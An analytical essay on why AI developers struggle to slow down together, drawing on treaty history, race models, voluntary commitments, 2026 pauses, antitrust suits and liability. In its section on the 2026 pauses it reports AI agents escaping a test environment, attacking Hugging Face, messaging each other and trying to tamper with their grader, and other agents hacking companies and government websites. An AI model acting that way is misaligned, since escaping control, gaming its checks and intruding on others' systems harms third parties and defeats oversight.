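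These experiments suggest that to avoid a disaster together, governments must not only fear it but also know fairly precisely where it begins. The participants were students with equal stakes, so the result may not carry over fully to governments. If it does, any agreement to stop short of dangerous AI will be difficult, because the parties would need to know where the danger begins.

### Refrigerators and anthrax

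The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success among environmental treaties. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The treaty barred members from trading these chemicals with non-members, and later from buying some products containing CFCs from them. A fund created in 1990 has paid developing countries more than $3 billion towards the cost of switching to other chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

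Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments had promised little more than they were already prepared to do, and note that most of the cuts came before the treaty was ratified. Barrett agrees that the ban was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have wanted it even if no other country had acted. But the treaty also had to attract poorer countries and prevent production from moving to non-members. The fund helped with the first task and the trade ban with both. Montreal is therefore good evidence that trade measures and payments can bring more countries into a treaty, but in this case the largest polluters already wanted to act.

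Cheating was also easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that levels of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were falling more slowly than they should have been. A year later, researchers measuring the air in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the extra emissions to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections to check compliance. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them alongside its nuclear arsenal, so complying required little more of it. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty, signed it, and then expanded its own biological weapons programme under the cover of a supposedly civilian agency, Biopreparat. The programme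 eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the only formal remedy under the Biological Weapons Convention was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

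The Soviet breach stayed largely hidden for almost twenty years. If each year is a round of the restraint game, a breach hidden that long benefits the party that commits it unless *d* is at least about 0.95.

Inspections might not have exposed the programme quickly, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Negotiators spent several years on an inspection agreement, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and military secrets.

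### Nuclear restraint and nuclear inspections

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains part of this, but the United States also refrained from using them against opponents that had none, including North Vietnam and Iraq. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a norm against using nuclear weapons had developed. In the 1950s, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that public opinion set nuclear weapons apart from others, and he wanted to remove the distinction. Tannenwald found that by the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders hardly considered using them. Violations of this norm are easier to detect than violations of a ban on germ weapons, because nobody can secretly drop a nuclear bomb on an enemy.

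Later survey experiments raised doubts about how deeply Americans hold the norm against using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory that might be building a nuclear bomb. When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, only about one person in five preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional strike 45 percent, about half preferred the nuclear one.

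Sagan and Valentino then posed a harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents imagined a war with Iran that the United States could win either by a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or by a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city. More than half preferred the nuclear strike. Nearly half preferred it even when it would kill two million civilians.

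Survey respondents don't have to order a nuclear strike, and Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about officials. But she also thought public opinion helped restrain those officials, and the surveys suggest it might not restrain a president who believed a strike would save many American lives. The long record of non-use probably has several causes, including fear of retaliation and of setting a precedent, and nobody can separate their effects without a crisis that tests them.

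Limits on the number of nuclear weapons need closer checking than a norm against using them. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each and let each side inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The State Department later reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024.

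In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back inspections. The treaty had already been extended once, the most its text allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The right to inspect expired with it, almost six years after the last inspection. Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile.

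## Voluntary restraint among competing AI developers

Governments have authority over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. But no American law in 2026 limited how fast these companies could improve their models, so any slowing had to come from the companies themselves. They mostly relied on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Two of them slowed down that year, so we can compare what developers promised with what they did.

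### Why developers race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

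A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from divergent values or from wanting the profits.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *se*ε/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if μ/(*en*) is 1 or more.

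The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1 and gives the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In a model of competing AI developers, more teams and more enmity between them generally make disaster more likely. Extra teams can reduce the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

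Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If they know every team's capability, the leader can be only so careful before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake by taking more risk. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2, and the race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster.

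This complicates proposals to open developers to inspection. In the repeated game, restraint depends on noticing breaches quickly, but in this model, all developers become less careful when they learn how close their rivals are. Inspectors could avoid the problem by reporting on a developer's precautions but not its progress.

The teams in the model race only once and cannot make agreements. Real developers race again with every new AI system, so they can respond to what rivals did last time. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes a more recent model with two players, in which the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the benefit of winning. Depending on the stakes and the gap between the players, both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear being exploited, or the leader may pause while the other races.

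### Five conditions for cooperation

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety:

- High trust: each developer thinks the others will probably hold back too.
- Shared upside: all of them gain a lot if all hold back.
- Low exposure: a developer that holds back alone loses little.
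- Low advantage: a developer that pushes ahead alone gains little.
- Shared downside: all of them lose a lot if all push ahead.

Trust makes no difference in the original restraint game, but it matters once the advantage of pushing ahead shrinks. Suppose customers or insurers punish reckless developers, so that pushing ahead alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. A developer should then hold back if it thinks the other is at least 67 percent likely to do the same. The table shows how one further change would lower that threshold.

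| Further change | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Low exposure: holding back alone is worth 0.5, not 0 | 50% |
| Shared downside: mutual pushing is worth 0.5, not 1 | 50% |
| Shared upside: mutual restraint is worth 4, not 3 | 40% |

With all these changes together, holding back is never the worse choice, even for a developer that trusts nobody.

Voluntary restraint is harder when AI helps to build its successor. If each model speeds up work on the next, a small lead can grow into a large one, which increases both the advantage of pushing ahead and the risk to a developer that holds back alone.

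### A race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues that competition can also reward restraint. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, then uses "market-like forces" to spread it. He does not use the term to mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, rivals that neglect safety lose staff and sales, so they gain less by pushing ahead, and this works even if nobody agrees on values.

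Amodei admits that leading the industry gives Anthropic more power to improve other companies' practices, but also accelerates the field. This acceleration is the main objection of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who says Anthropic induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei says a company that isn't in front can still influence others, though less powerfully, so Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence from leading justifies the extra speed.

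The race model gives a rough idea of what Anthropic would have to achieve. With an enmity of 1, μ = 1 and no information, adding a fifth team lowers every team's safety from 0.25 to 0.2. To offset this, the fifth team would have to persuade the winner to be 25% more careful than it would otherwise have been. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic has done this.

Recruits and customers can also reward only the practices they know about, so the mechanism should work better for public practices, such as releasing a safety report, than for what happens during training. Mowshowitz adds that a candidate might praise a practice merely to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the company she left about her reasons for leaving.

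### Promises up to February 2026

In July 2023 seven developers made eight commitments to the White House, and the number of companies later rose to 16. They promised, for example, to have models tested before release and to protect model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

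A company that scored zero may have protected its model weights well without disclosing it. But a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure a rival deciding whether to hold back, even if the company keeps it.

The companies that signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further, promising to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company chose its own level, however, so two companies could keep the same promise while taking very different risks.

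Anthropic had already made a similar promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes sense for a company worried about exposure. A pause by one developer may do little for safety if a less careful rival takes its place. But the race model with full information predicts that a company with a narrow lead will be the most reckless, so a pledge that lapses when rivals are close does so when it is most needed. The episode also shows how easily a developer can withdraw a promise made to nobody in particular.

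### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development. In effect, they described a collective action problem among developers and wanted someone to change the incentives.

The same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that can act on their own, escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and that the company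 noticed this only after the attack.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the attack on 12 September as a reason to slow AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misguided group of agents could take over the internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wanted progress to continue at a pace that safety work could match, and proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek wider agreement with authoritarian states.

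Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). This is the clearest public example of a race to the top, though it began with a promise fairly easy to match. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

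OpenAI and Anthropic did more than promise:

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training by trial and reward, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was persistent but too prone to unauthorised behaviour |
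| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for security and safeguards |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to help develop later ones, for its first 14 days | Limiting AI's ability to improve itself |

OpenAI said it would resume the training it stopped in September only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). These were real delays, but they are weak evidence of a norm. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to fix the problem, even if it doesn't care what its rivals think. Downs and colleagues had the same doubt about many treaties.

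Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead.

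Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei called the various setbacks "costly delays". It adds that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Amodei was campaigning for legislation. A reputation for caution could help with both, so Anthropic may have accepted the delay partly for its own later benefit.

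The 14-day rule is less demanding. A developer that trained a new frontier model every four months would do without its newest model in this research about 12 percent of the time, and could use the previous model instead. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes the rule as a limit on full self-improvement, in which an AI system uses each gain to make the next. The rule would matter more if models began to produce successors within days.

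### What outsiders could check

Anyone can see whether a developer has put a model on sale, but not whether a developer that holds one back would otherwise have sold it. Training is harder to observe. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to tell whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day rule unless an insider reports a breach.

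Amodei considers embedded evaluators essential to any agreement on the pace of AI development. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had started working with evaluators by November. But Mowshowitz says that developers are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither fact shows that an evaluator has hidden anything,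 but a contract of that size gives Accenture a financial reason not to embarrass Anthropic.

Without such access, a failure can stay hidden for months. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A four-month delay in disclosure is a serious weakness if developers expect the next few models to decide the winner.

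On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's. They promised four layers of oversight, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
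- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet to establish common standards. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal means of enforcing it.

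Reuters reported that administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum internal standards, and it would "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates let outsiders check for the first time whether a company has hired an auditor. They may not learn what the auditor finds, because the promised reports go to the company's own board. Government involvement does not guarantee openness either. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the White House had met leading developers to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models, and that it was not publishing the rules.

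### When restraint looks like a cartel

The restraint game also describes two firms setting prices. Each earns more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law bars them from agreeing to keep prices high, because customers benefit from the undercutting. A pact to slow down AI has the same structure, and whether it is desirable depends on how it affects people other than the developers.

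On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They say the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies on the executives' exchange of 12 September and on the July statement by employees.

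The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of slowing down together, because they think competition holds each company responsible for its own conduct.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that both remarks are now part of the case.

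The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. American courts do not infer one merely because competitors behave alike, and several executives praising the same essay may not have agreed to anything. If they prove one, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider a defence that competition itself was harmful.

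Officials have been more relaxed about cooperation on safety than about a pact on speed. Mondaq collects several of their views. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought existing law was sufficient and invited developers to bring him their concerns. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the largest companies from newcomers. Some smaller technology firms share that worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

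Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy under which companies may share technical information about cyberattacks. If OpenAI tells Google exactly how its agents passed messages to one another, Google can close the same gap, and both companies remain free to decide what to build and when to sell it. If they instead agree to release nothing before January, they stop competing on release dates. Agreements on how much to spend on training or how capable a model may be would also limit competition. Antitrust law is therefore more permissive about sharing technical information than about coordinating pace, which was Amodei's main aim.

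In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on safety cooperation. It can also review a proposed arrangement in advance and say whether it intends to object. Either step would reassure developers, but private plaintiffs could still sue, though a court might find the guidance persuasive. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such pacts. Only Congress could grant a full exemption, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would support one.

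Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf's suspicion of the proposal is reasonable, because a pact among the leading developers could protect their positions as well as the public, and an exemption that let them set the pace would not by itself oblige them to use the extra time on safety.

### Why the nuclear operators had it easier

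Developers meet some of the conditions under which norms have lasted elsewhere. They are few in number, they deal with one another repeatedly, and an accident at one can damage them all. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Nuclear operators reasoned much the same way after Three Mile Island.

But developers compete for customers and staff and guard their methods closely, which the nuclear operators had little reason to do. Like Ellickson's whalers in a declining industry, developers who think AI will soon improve itself may also see little value in a reputation for restraint ten years from now.

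The accord adds the outside auditors that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked, but it too has no penalty for members that fall short. Auditors report any faults to the board of the company that hired them, whereas the nuclear inspectors could go to a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission can compel developers to hand over documents and has opened an investigation into several for possible unfair or deceptive practices. It might punish a company for lying about its safeguards, but it has no inspectors inside the companies.

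So far, individual companies have chosen to delay, mostly after accidents, but voluntary restraint has not produced a limit on pace that developers would have reason to keep if a rival broke it. Antitrust law makes such a limit harder to reach, because a penalty strong enough to deter a breach could look like collusion. If one signatory had no auditor by 31 December, the other five could criticise it in public, but they could be back in court if they agreed to stop doing business with it, as diamond dealers do with a member who won't pay.

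## Legal rules, liability and private regulators for AI developers

A government can fine an AI developer without the antitrust risk that rival companies would face if they punished it together. It can also make developers pay for the harm they cause, or require them to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. So far, lawmakers have mostly required developers to publish and report information, backed by fines that vary widely in size.

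### The laws in force

The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All of them must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

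California and New York drew their lines at 10²⁶ operations and aimed at large companies.

| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Makers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Makers of models above 10²⁶, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Makers of models above 10²⁶ that earn over $500 million a year |
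| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, protect weights, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
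| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes it, along with the California and New York acts, as a transparency law that Anthropic supported.

Whether a fine deters a developer depends heavily on its size. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain $100 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model a few weeks early. The largest European fine would be $600 million, which would deter the developer if it thought the chance of being fined was above one in six. A single Californian fine of $1 million would not deter it even if the state caught every breach. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

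Neither the Commission nor California's attorney general seems to have announced a fine under these rules by early December 2026. SB 53 requires a company to follow a framework that it writes itself, and a dispute in February showed how hard it may be to prove a breach. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model so skilled at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

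### Three proposals from late 2026

Amodei called for stronger federal rules on 30 November. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises his five principles:

- Developers must assess a new frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test models, with a power to block any that pose an unacceptable risk.
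- Independent evaluators must work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers must wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- Regulators can block the training or use of a model whose abilities have outrun its safeguards.

The waiting period is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic imposed on itself. A developer that trained a much more capable model every four months would be unable to use its newest model in this research for half to three quarters of the time, compared with about 12 percent under a 14-day wait. If a law made every developer wait, a careful developer would not fall behind its competitors by waiting, at least not those in the same country.

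Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Amodei's chances of getting a law passed to improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. However, President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. They wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and each developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing the next one. The limits could rise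 as safety techniques improved. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. A shared measure would help developers recognise the same threshold, and Amodei welcomed the idea. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

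OpenAI's plan has a larger gap, because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it early. Their plan could solve the common-rule game described earlier by giving developers a limit to agree on, but it leaves the restraint game largely unchanged. If Congress set the limit instead, companies could obey it without making an agreement that might prompt another antitrust suit.

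Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill they introduced in September. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. The pause would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

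The department could order a company to disconnect or disable a dangerous system. Reckless violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could also forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The threat of prison helps with a weakness of fines, because executives can pass a fine on to shareholders but not a prison sentence.

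The definition is the hardest part of the bill to apply. AI already exceeds human ability at many tasks, and regulators would have to decide when it does so at enough of them. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that did not know where a disaster began failed to avoid it. Legislators can set a limit without knowing where the danger starts, but developers and regulators will then argue about whether a given model has crossed it. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in December, so they will lapse with the old Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to bring the proposal back in January.

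### Do the rules protect the largest developers?

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic since October 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that hurt its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing a proposed testing agency to the offices where Americans queue for a driving licence. He said models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead.

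His most specific complaint is about a bill Anthropic drafted, which was circulating in Congress in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his claim that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He added that a startup adapting someone else's free model of that size would presumably have to follow every rule that applies to the model's maker, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

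Compliance costs that don't vary with a company's size give large developers an advantage over small ones. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion and 20 percent for one earning $100 million. The large developer might therefore welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety.

Amodei replied that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies" (quoted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026, on the conservative blog Hot Air). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June supports his claim. It covers only developers that pass the 10²⁵ threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so it would exempt the startup in the example. However, Sacks was attacking a draft bill, which could differ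 from the framework or lose its exemptions in Congress.

Lawmakers could meet much of Sacks's objection without giving up the rules. They could write the revenue and spending tests into the statute. They could also copy the European Commission, whose 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the maker of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Sacks is right that 10²⁵ operations no longer marks the frontier, but Anthropic has a reason to set the threshold below the frontier, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

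His worry about queues is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how long a new agency would take. Anthropic's framework suggests some protections against an overbearing agency, such as making it sue instead of imposing penalties itself, or letting it act only on listed violations like a missing evaluation. Each protection would also make the agency slower to stop a dangerous model.

### Complying on paper

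Other critics fear that the rules will be too easy to satisfy. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own decisions. He argues that compulsory testing has the same weakness, since the main developers already test their models and a test matters only if somebody must act on a bad result.

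Anthropic's framework partly addresses this. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, question the company and publish its own assessment, including any disagreement with the company about how dangerous the models are. Penalties for misleading statements would increase with the company's revenue and with repeated violations. Employees could report problems without retaliation.

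That should make lying risky, but it does less to prevent reports that are accurate but irrelevant. A company can truthfully describe twenty tests that its model passed without running a test the model would have failed. An evaluator who works inside the company is more likely to notice the missing test, so access to staff and records is more valuable than a longer list of required documents.

### Paying for harm

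Sacks's own remedy is liability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei also wants to keep liability, but as an addition to regulation. He would not let a company escape a lawsuit just because it had complied with the rules.

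Liability has some of the advantages of Coase's bargain. No official has to decide which precautions are worth taking, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents can compare the cost of each safeguard with the harm it prevents. But the developer will count only the harm it might have to pay for.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion because a court can take no more than the company has. A $2 billion safeguard that halved the risk would be worth buying, since it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. But it would reduce the company's expected loss by only $500 million, so the company would leave it out.

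The largest developers are worth more than this. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public. But much of a developer's market value consists of profits that investors expect in future, and a disaster would wipe these out just when victims were seeking compensation. After some disasters, there would also be nobody to sue or no court to hear the case.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, suggests a way around the limit. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed that a company had been running a risk too large for it to pay for. In the example, the company ignores $9 billion of the expected harm. If the same carelessness has a 20 percent chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $45 billion, which the company could afford, would add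 the missing $9 billion to its expected costs.

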